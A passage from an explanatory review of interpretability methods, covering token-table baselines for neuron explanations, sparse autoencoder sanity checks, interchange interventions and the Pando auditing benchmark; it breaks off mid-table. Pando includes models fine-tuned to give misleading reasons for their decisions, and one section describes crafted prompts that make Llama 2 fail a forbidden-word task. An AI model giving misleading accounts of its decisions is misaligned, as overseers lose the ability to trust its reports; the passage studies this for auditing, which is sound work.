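A neuron that one lookup table predicts poorly may be predicted well by another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that respond mainly to a particular letter and to tokens beginning with it, which a table of current tokens can capture. Another neuron activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, so a table of previous tokens predicts it much better than a table of current tokens. A third kind depends on the token's position in the text, which a table of positions can capture. The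 baseline for a neuron should therefore include a few such tables.

### High-scoring explanations that are wrong

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4 explanations of 300 neurons, sampled from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8 (about the top 0.6%). For each neuron, they collected one set of sentences containing words or phrases that fit the explanation and another containing text that activated the neuron.

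Precision is the share of phrases fitting the explanation that activated the neuron, and recall is the share of activating phrases that fit the explanation. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations were therefore informative, but they often predicted activations that did not occur and missed ones that did. For instance, GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week", but the neuron did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence and did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

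Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), partly because the simulation score used only five top-activating and five random excerpts. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 5%, so the mistake about "2001" will usually go undetected. A token table would avoid this mistake because it has separate entries for "2000" and "2001".

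The research group EleutherAI points out that simulation scoring also tends to give high scores to overly broad explanations. If a feature responds to "stop" only in some contexts, a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. EleutherAI's alternative, called detection, asks a language model which whole passages contain the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) found a similar insensitivity in many other common metrics, whose scores stay the same after massive changes to the labels that mark where a concept occurs.

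Huang's tests count any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the strongest ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker ones often come from very different inputs. A defender of the explanations who dismissed weak activations as noise could therefore be ignoring most of what the neuron does.

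Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explained neurons causally affect the model's output. A model that correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" must use the year somewhere. If a neuron explained as "years" carries that information, giving it the activation it has for a different year should change the answer to match. They found little or no such effect for the explained neurons. That result doesn't rule out that a neuron responds to years, because the model may spread the information over many neurons, so that changing one has little effect.

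### Autoencoder features that respond to tokens

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Here x is the list of activations at one position, each d is a learned direction, each z is the strength of that direction at this position, and b is a constant. Almost all the z values are zero. Each direction is an SAE feature. Researchers explain each feature in words and score the explanation much as they do for neurons.

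In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a widely used SAE for GPT-2 small and found that many of its features mostly track short pieces of text. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. In layer 8, 76% of the features activated on at least one token alone. Only a minority responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and those features looked more interesting to the researchers.

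One proposed explanation for SAE features that respond to short token sequences is that SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction of common inputs. Some short sequences are millions of times more frequent than others, and the last few tokens determine much of the activation even in deep layers. Devoting features to the common sequences is therefore an efficient way to reduce the total error.

So Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a token table of its own. For each token t, the table stores a list of numbers that goes straight into the reconstruction:

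x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + table(t).

Each entry starts as the activation that the token produces with no earlier text, and training then adjusts it. The features no longer have to encode what can be predicted from the current token alone. In layer 8, the new SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features activated on any single token. The advantage also appeared in a preliminary test on Pythia 1.4B.

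The researchers then rated 20 features from each SAE for complexity and consistency, without knowing which type of SAE each feature came from. A complexity of 1 means that the feature responds to single tokens, and 5 means that it tracks deeper meaning. Consistency measures how reliably the feature follows one pattern.

| SAE | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with token table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
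| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with token table | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary because the samples are small. The table for GPT-2 small holds about 39 million numbers, roughly twice as many as the rest of the SAE, although only one entry is used at each position.

Newer SAEs still learn many surface features. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 features from an SAE for Qwen3.5-9B. A feature passed their test if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In this SAE, 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% in an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text. The features that failed aren't all token detectors, since a feature with no recognisable pattern also fails.

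### Features in random networks

If features can reflect the statistics of text, an SAE might find them even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE. They scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to tell correctly marked activating tokens from incorrectly marked ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

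In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random representation scored near chance, and its scores did not overlap with either network's. A random network therefore preserves enough information about which token is which to produce features that are easy to explain. In smaller models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

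Heap and colleagues could still find a difference by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If p is a token's share of the total activation in the feature's top examples, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ p × ln p.

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to four has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random networks, so the random networks' features were mostly specific to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful, because the control with random representations also had high entropy.

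Several SAE researchers accepted the result but not the broader doubts about SAEs. A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* endorses a remark in which Leo Gao, a co-author of the OpenAI neuron study, blames the evaluation methods and predicts that features from random networks would be much worse than those from real language models. According to the same discussion, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the findings valid but partly a product of the automated explanation method. Single-token features are the easiest kind to explain, so an SAE full of them scores well.

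Older evidence supports the developers. When Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer network with random weights in 2023, they found many single-token features but could make little sense of the rest. A study of chess models also found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that average explanation scores fail to show that SAEs learn more from trained networks. The two sides largely agree on that point, and a token table is a direct way to remove the features that cause the problem.

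### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed all the feature directions at random values. Another did the same with the weights that determine when each feature activates. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

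On Gemma 2 2B, explanations of the soft-frozen features scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The soft-frozen version also matched the trained one at changing a chosen fact, such as the country a city belongs to, while leaving other facts about the city intact. But this baseline is partly trained. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its total length. The stricter baselines did worse on several tests. With fixed random directions, the score for editing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training, and the SAE reconstructed 0.58 of the variation in the activations, against 0.85. Yet fixed directions matched full training, at 0.70, in one test of how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. With tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any concept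 by chance.

The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how SAEs are currently evaluated, not passing judgment on SAEs themselves. Chanin (2026) adds in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two metrics in the standard SAE test suite should not be used and that the others are noisier than researchers had assumed. Repeated runs are therefore needed to tell whether a small difference in score between a trained SAE and a baseline is real.

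### Circuits made of plain neurons

The simplest alternative to an SAE is to use the model's own neurons, which require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units by importance on 300 sentence pairs and tested circuits of different sizes on 40 new pairs.

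A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. The neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used the MLP's final output instead of its neurons' activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by estimating importance with RelP, which simplifies the model's nonlinear steps during the calculation, instead of integrated gradients, which is noisier.

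The result removes one argument for SAEs, that circuits of neurons must be far larger than circuits of SAE features, but it doesn't make individual neurons easy to understand. Each of the 200 neurons still needs an explanation that beats a token table. A simple rule also solves the task. The verb agrees with the first noun in three of the four sentence patterns and with the second noun in the fourth.

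### Subtracting the table first

A token table and a verbal explanation often predict the same part of a neuron's activity. To find out what the explanation adds, one can subtract the table's prediction and score the explanation on the remainder:

remainder = activation − table(token).

The simulator's predictions need the same adjustment, which subtracts the simulator's average prediction for a token from each of its predictions for that token. The correlation between the two sets of differences shows whether the explanation predicts when the same token will produce more or less activity than usual.

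Suppose a neuron has the activations below, and a lookup table built from other text assigns 5 to "stop" and 0 to the other four tokens. The last three columns show a simulator's predictions from explanations A ("the word 'stop'"), B ("the word 'stop', especially as a place"), and C ("'stop' after a negative word").

| Text up to the token | Activation | Table | Remainder | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
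| "don't stop" | 9 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| "won't stop" | 7 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| "the bus stop" | 1 | 5 | −4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| "the next stop" | 3 | 5 | −2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Four other tokens (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original activations, A has a correlation of 0.75, B 0.64 and C 0.95. The lookup table also has a correlation of 0.75. All three explanations seem reasonably good, and B seems only slightly worse than A.

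After the subtraction, A predicts no differences at all, so it adds nothing to the lookup table. C's average prediction on "stop" is 5, which leaves differences of 5, 5, −5 and −5, and their correlation with the remainder is 0.95. B's differences are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and their correlation is −0.95. B's claim about places is backwards, but the original score didn't show this because B named the correct word.

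The share of variance that the table leaves unexplained is worth reporting, because even a perfect score on the remainders would matter little if that share were only 1%. Here the squared remainders add up to 40 and the squared deviations of the original activations from their mean add up to 90, so the share is 44%. The table should come from text separate from the test text, because a token that occurs only once would otherwise have a remainder of zero. For rare tokens, the table can use the neuron's overall average. The test text should include the same tokens in several contexts.

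Ablation scoring can use the same baseline. Computing D(mean) with the table's values instead of the neuron's overall mean gives a score of 0 to an explanation that preserves the model's output only as well as the table does.

Even C may succeed because of a short word sequence. GPT-2 splits both "don't" and "won't" so that they end in the token "'t", which means "don't stop" and "won't stop" both contain the sequence "'t stop". If a table of two-token sequences listed an average activity of 8 for "'t stop", 1 for "bus stop" and 3 for "next stop", it would account for 95% of the variance in the remainder, compared with 90% for C. A sentence such as "don't ever stop" could distinguish C from the table, because C predicts high activity there, while the table's prediction depends on "ever stop".

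## Test inputs on which a mechanism and a statistical fit disagree

Most prompts in an ordinary test set can't favour one account over the other because both predict the same output. On the 26,000 IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, the one-line rule and the 26-head circuit give different names only 202 times. Adding more prompts of the same kind is therefore a slower way to choose between the accounts than looking for inputs, or interventions on the network, for which they predict different outputs.

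### Building a separating test

1. Write down what each account predicts, including for inputs unlike those used to build it.
2. Find or construct inputs on which the predictions differ.
3. Add control inputs that look equally unusual but on which the accounts agree. If the model fails on these too, the unusual format may be to blame.
4. Fix the predictions and the score before running the model.
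5. Measure each account's agreement with the model.
6. Repair the losing account in the simplest way that fits the results, and look for inputs that separate the repaired version from the winner.

For IOI, one such input mentions Mary a second time: "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so the one-line rule cannot choose between them. A repaired rule, "choose the name that was not mentioned last", gives "Mary" every time. The circuit explanation predicts more errors, because the duplicate token heads should now mark Mary as repeated too. Wang and colleagues tried prompts with an extra mention of the indirect object, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name far more often than its usual 1%. That favours the circuit over the repaired rule, though a rule that lowers a name's score each time it recurs would also predict more errors.

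### Repeated random tokens

A model might continue a passage correctly by using word-sequence counts from its training corpus, or by using induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. A sequence of 50 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and written twice can distinguish these explanations. In the first copy, neither method predicts tokens better than guessing. In the second, corpus counts still don't help, because most of these token pairs never occur in real text, but copying predicts nearly every token correctly. A model that picked tokens at random from the prompt would be right about 2% of the time.

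Success on this test rules out corpus counts, but not counts made within the prompt. Testing for those requires a prompt in which matching the last token and matching the last two tokens lead to different predictions. Let p, q, x, y and z be random tokens. The prompt contains "p x y" once and "q x z" twice, with other random tokens in between, and ends in "p x". A head that matches only the last token favours z over y by two to one, while a strict 3-gram count predicts y.

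The smoothed formula that D'Angelo and colleagues derived can predict either y or z, depending on β. With two tokens of context, y gets a weight of exp(2β) and z gets 2 × exp(β), so the formula predicts y if exp(β) is greater than 2. With n copies of "q x z", it predicts y only if exp(β) is greater than n. The number of copies at which the model switches from y to z therefore gives an estimate of exp(β). If different random tokens give very different estimates, the formula leaves out something that affects the model's predictions.

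### Modular addition

Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. A table of the training pairs has no entries for the other pairs, so it can't explain those correct answers.

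The algorithm that they found inside the network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, through the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The network then combines the two inputs using standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

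cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For 60 + 70 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113, which corresponds to k full turns, so the score is 1, the highest possible. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because adding 113 only adds full turns around the circle.

The network adds up these scores for several values of k, because with only one value, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high or too low scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Its two scores add up to 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer.

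The rotation algorithm and the ordinary rule "add, then take the remainder" both give the right answer for every unseen pair, but the rotation algorithm also predicts which wrong answers should score close to the right one. The scores of the wrong answers therefore distinguish the two. Nanda and colleagues also checked the algorithm by examining the weights and by ablating particular frequencies (values of k).

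Testing on unseen pairs doesn't rule out every simple fit to the training data either. In addition modulo 113, 60 + 70 gives 17. A nearest-neighbour predictor that copies the answer for 60 + 69 or 60 + 71 is off by one, but averaging those two answers, 16 and 18, gives 17. Averaging works whenever both neighbouring pairs are in the training data, except when the correct answer is 0 or 112. For 56 + 57, which gives 0, the neighbours' answers are 112 and 1, and their average is 56.5. Pairs near the wrap-around are therefore the ones to test if the rival explanation is smooth interpolation.

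### Rules with a missing case

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task on which interpolation has to fail. The task uses rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from training.

Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which gives 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0, so the nearest neighbours predict 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000 gives 0, so a vote among all seven visible patterns also predicts 0, by four to three. Gray proves that several other methods based on similarity also get the hidden case wrong.

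A two-layer transformer can predict the hidden pattern correctly. With long training, 47 of 60 runs reached at least 70% accuracy on it, and the best reached 100%. With shorter training, only 8 of 80 runs succeeded. The network had indirect evidence because it learned to predict four successive rows, and a wrong value for a hidden cell causes errors in visible cells in later rows. But a simple predictor can use the same evidence by trying both 0 and 1 for the missing case and keeping whichever reproduces the later rows.

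This problem with the choice of rival is easier to see in another experiment, where each input is five numbers from 0 to 63, such as 20, 6, 3, 19 and 9. The transformer has to work out which two operations turn 20, 6 and 3 into 19, and then apply the second one to 9. Here, 20 XOR 6 is 18, and 18 OR 3 is 19, so the output should include "18 OR 9 = 27". There are seven operations on binary digits, and therefore 49 ordered pairs. For each pair, Gray trained the transformer without it and then tested the transformer on it.

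| Pair left out | Transformer | Nearest neighbours | Kernel regression | Learned operation tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 0% | 13.8% | 100% |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3% | 0% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| XOR, then NOR | 53.4% | 0% | 11.8% | 99.6% |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% | 0% | 7.2% | 99.8% |

The transformer does more than compare raw numbers. It averaged 41.8% across all 49 pairs, with a low of 9.2%. Nearest neighbours scored zero on every pair, and kernel regression, which blends the answers to similar problems, averaged 4.3%.

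The predictor in the last column is a better guide to what else the network might be doing. It estimates a table for each operation from the training problems, tries every pair of tables, and keeps the pair that produces the fourth number. Although it is still a fit to the training data, it succeeds because it stores the operations separately and can combine them in new ways, whereas nearest neighbours treats each problem as a single unit. So a network that beats nearest neighbours on unseen combinations may still be looking up each part in a table. If the proposed mechanism breaks a task into parts, the statistical model it is compared with should do the same.

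The tables had an advantage because Gray built the two-step form of the problem into them, while the transformer had to learn it. They also describe this transformer poorly. They are nearly always right, so they match its answers only about as often as it is right, which is roughly 73% of the time for XOR followed by OR and 28% for a right shift followed by XOR. A better rival explanation would be tables fitted to the transformer's own answers on the other 48 pairs, including its mistakes, and then used to predict its answers on the missing pair.

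Gray also replaced the third and fourth numbers in selected inputs with values that fit a different second operation. The transformer then named the new operation 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the operation. This result is evidence against a predictor that has only linked certain numbers with certain answers, but not against the learned tables, which predict the same change.

### When the mechanism is a collection of rules

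Researchers sometimes look for an algorithm inside a network and find something closer to a statistical fit. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) studied how four language models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to reproduce most of this behaviour for a given operation.

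Many of these neurons follow a rough rule. One is active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties of a single operand, such as whether it is even. No single rule needs to identify the answer. Suppose one rule raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three, so its logit rises the most.

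Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such rules. Ablating the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts to which the rule applied, and usually by less on other prompts. Ablating neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

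The account explains mistakes less well. The researchers expected failed prompts to have too few applicable rules, but those prompts had more on average than successful ones. The neurons did give the correct answer slightly less total support on failed prompts. The findings may also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. All four models can read a number such as 226 as one token, but a model that reads one digit at a time might more easily learn the written method taught in school.

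The mechanism has nearly the same form as a simple predictor. Each neuron adds its activation, multiplied by a weight, to the score of every possible answer, just as a CRF adds up weighted features. One could therefore fit a model with features such as "the result is between 150 and 180" to Llama's answers without access to its neurons. Even if that model predicted Llama's answers and errors as well as the mechanism does, the mechanism would still let a researcher predict which problems Llama would do worse on after the neurons for one rule were removed.

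A transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello appears to work similarly. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found its predictions rely on many heuristics. Earlier researchers had found a representation of the board in the network's activations. These findings are compatible, since many small rules could together keep track of the board. Nikankin and colleagues note that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves reliably, but no heuristic is likely to cover every possible sum.

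Later work on arithmetic has not settled on one mechanism. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that general-purpose models also use the rotation method. This method may overlap with the heuristics, because a rule about remainders is periodic, like sines and cosines. Nikankin and colleagues had already described such periodic features, found in earlier work, as one part of a more complex mechanism.

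### Swapping internal values

Some explanations of a network predict the same output for every input, so no test input can distinguish them. For example, a network could check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10 by sorting them or by looking for duplicates, and both methods always give the correct answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes 600 transformers that perform this task with at least 96% accuracy, using six different algorithms. Comparing the transformers' internal representations could still distinguish the algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between those and the two counting algorithms.

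A more direct test swaps an internal value between two inputs. The school method for adding two-digit numbers carries a 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more, so the carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. A researcher can run a network on 27 + 64 and replace its internal carry with the one from 18 + 11. If the network uses the school method, it should then output 81 instead of 91, because the 1 is no longer added to the tens. An input-output table predicts 91 for 27 + 64 but makes no prediction for the swap, because it contains no carry to replace.

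The difficulty is finding the carry. Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, which also hold other information. Researchers therefore train a mapping φ that rearranges the activations h into new coordinates, a few of which should hold the variable. They swap those coordinates and then reverse the mapping:

h(new) = φ⁻¹(φ(h(base)), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h(source))).

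The base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that takes two pairs of objects and must classify the pairs as alike, meaning that both match or both differ, or not alike. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Earlier experiments found no set of neurons that held the result for a single pair, but a simple rotation of the activations revealed it, and swapping it had the predicted effect.

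### Mappings that can make any network pass

The mapping is a fitted model, and a flexible one can produce the expected answers without finding anything the network uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the mapping is unrestricted. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every output, each layer has some activations that produce it. A sufficiently complex mapping can then act as a lookup table that identifies both inputs from their activations and substitutes new activations that lead to the required answer.

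This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for IOI that records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained mappings for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complex enough mapping, swaps succeeded 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The problem therefore extends beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

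The mapping had low accuracy on test prompts with names that had been held out of its training data. It had learned how to handle particular names rather than a general distinction between the two orders. Tests on new prompts with familiar names did not reveal this.

Another response is to allow only simple mappings. With linear mappings, the 410-million-parameter model's swap accuracy rose during training roughly in line with its accuracy on IOI. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of mappings. They argue that the class should depend on what the explanation is for, and that generalisation and prediction are the most useful guides for choosing it.

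How much that limit matters depends on how networks store information. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear mapping. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear representations strong, although some of it comes from small networks. If they are right, a linear test will miss some real mechanisms, but a more flexible test may find mechanisms that don't exist.

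Even linear mappings can give false evidence for a mechanism. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for a mechanism that makes no sense in English, in which the gender of a subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. They trained a linear mapping on Pythia 1B so that swapping "man" for "woman" internally would change "is" to "are", and it did. The mapping combined a direction in the activations that distinguishes men from women with another that changes the verb, and the swap created a link between them that the model doesn't normally use.

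In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear mapping appeared to find a plausible mechanism for two-digit addition, the carry. But removing the two-dimensional part of the activations it identified lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.1%. Swapping that part between inputs could therefore control the answer even though the model barely needed it for addition. This undermines the evidence that the mapping had found a carry, though Llama may still have one, because other components may compensate for the loss.

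An older version of this objection was that some swaps use directions that normally have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions, so using them is not a fault in itself. *Parasite Features* accepts that this kind of overlap can play a role, but treats a combination of causally unrelated directions as unfaithful. In its two misleading cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output, whereas for real subject–verb agreement the two could be aligned.

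A high swap accuracy is therefore more convincing if the mapping also works on new names or numbers, fails on an untrained copy of the network, and finds something whose removal hurts performance on the task. Testing an absurd algorithm as well, such as the one linking gender to verb number, shows how easily the mapping can fit a false account. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under swaps does not establish where each variable is represented. That requires a separate claim about which parts of the network correspond to which variables.

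### A failure found from the inside

Looking inside a model can also suggest test inputs that a researcher might not otherwise try. One team studied how Llama 2 chat models obey an instruction not to say a particular word, even when that word is the correct answer to a question. The simple predictor here is "answer correctly unless the answer is forbidden".

The researchers found dozens of components that helped suppress the forbidden word, but these were too varied for them to explain the whole mechanism. However, some influential attention heads suppressed whatever word they attended to, and certain words could attract their attention without being forbidden. The researchers used this flaw to construct prompts with a few harmless extra words, some of which made the smaller model fail to give the correct answer even though it was allowed. The simple predictor predicts the correct answer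 on these prompts, so the failure is evidence for the explanation based on the faulty heads.

The trick worked only on some prompts, and the team couldn't find a version that worked on a much larger Llama 2 model. They took these irregularities as a sign that the behaviour may have no short, complete explanation. A critic replied that the analysis had led them to a real failure in the model, which is a success for a partial explanation. Trying random additions to the prompt might have found the same weakness. A fair comparison would give the random search as many attempts as the search guided by the attention heads.

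## Measuring what access to the internals adds

Researchers can measure what an interpretability tool adds by giving two predictors the same examples of a model's behaviour and giving only one of them the tool's output as well. Both then predict what the model does on new inputs, and the difference in accuracy is the tool's contribution. Zhong and colleagues built Pando, a collection of small language models with hidden decision trees, to make this comparison.

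### How Pando works

Each Pando model makes yes-or-no decisions in one of three settings: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. An input has ten fields, five with two possible values (such as new or used) and five with numbers (such as price). The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. Every path through the tree checks each of the rule's fields once, so the number of fields is the tree's depth. A tree of depth 2 might check whether a car is used, then apply one price limit to used cars and another to new ones.

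The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of each rule. They kept only models that followed the rule more than 95% of the time.

If a model can state its own rule, a tool has little left to discover, so the researchers also varied the explanations the models learned to give. A third of the models learned to follow each decision with a true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to give a misleading reason, taken from a second tree with entirely different fields. The rest learned to answer only yes or no. The researchers used 20 random trees for each combination of depth, setting and type of explanation, for a total of 720 models.

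For each model, a predictor gets ten random inputs with the model's decisions on them, then predicts the model's decisions on 90 others. In most predictors, GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples, along with one tool's output on the same inputs, and writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applies to the new inputs. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the fine-tuned model's decisions, even where those decisions depart from its planted rule.

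The tools include gradients, relevance patching (RelP), SAE features with their verbal descriptions, and circuit tracing, which produces a graph of how features influence each other and the output. They also include the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into token scores as if that layer were the last. One predictor has no access to the internals, but is given the model's continuation after "yes, because" or "no, because". The table gives the percentage of decisions each predictor got right.

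| Predictor | Models with no explanation | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Examples and the model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
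| Examples alone | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

On models with no explanation, RelP added 4.7 points to the accuracy from examples alone, and gradients added 2.9. SAE features made almost no difference, and circuit tracing lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Asking the model for a reason beat every tool on truthful models, but did slightly worse than using the examples alone on misleading ones.

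Most of these figures have a 90% margin of error of about 2 points either way. Comparisons within a column are the safest, because every predictor in a column was tested on the same models and examples. Each column uses different random trees, and some sets were probably easier than others. The vote among trees never uses the models' explanations, yet its accuracy ranges from 76.3% to 78.5% across columns.

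### The vote among decision trees

The vote starts with 200,000 random trees, 50,000 of each depth, and discards every tree that contradicts any of the ten decisions. The remaining trees vote on each new input. The vote was 2.1 points more accurate than language models given the same ten examples and no explanation. Part of RelP's lead over "examples alone" might therefore be achievable without access to the internals, by using the examples better. RelP's lead over the vote also shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.2 on misleading models, where an auditor would most want a tool that works.

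But the vote uses the fact that the rule is a tree of depth 1 to 4, which an auditor would rarely know, and takes its candidate thresholds from the values in the test inputs. Simple predictors without this information did much worse. Logistic regression, for example, averaged 63.5% in the two settings where the researchers tried it.

Adding RelP's scores to the vote, for example by giving more weight to trees that use high-scoring fields, would isolate RelP's contribution more fairly. A coding agent arrived at a similar method after testing 78 versions of the predictor over about 25 hours. Its final version combined RelP with one-field rules that a short program fitted to the examples. On car-buying models with no explanation, this version reached 82.7%, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone. The gain on misleading models was 0.8 points, and most of these gains were within the margins of error.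 The agent also tried SAE features, attention weights and other internal signals, but discarded them.

### How the gain changes with examples and depth

RelP helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples, it added about 10 points on the models with no explanation and on the misleading ones. With ten, it added 4.7 and 3.7 points, and the gain continued to shrink as the number of examples rose to 50.

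The complexity of the hidden rule also matters. The table covers models with ten examples and no explanation. Its last column shows RelP's effect on the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule.

| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, examples alone | Accuracy with RelP | Gain in accuracy | Gain in field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
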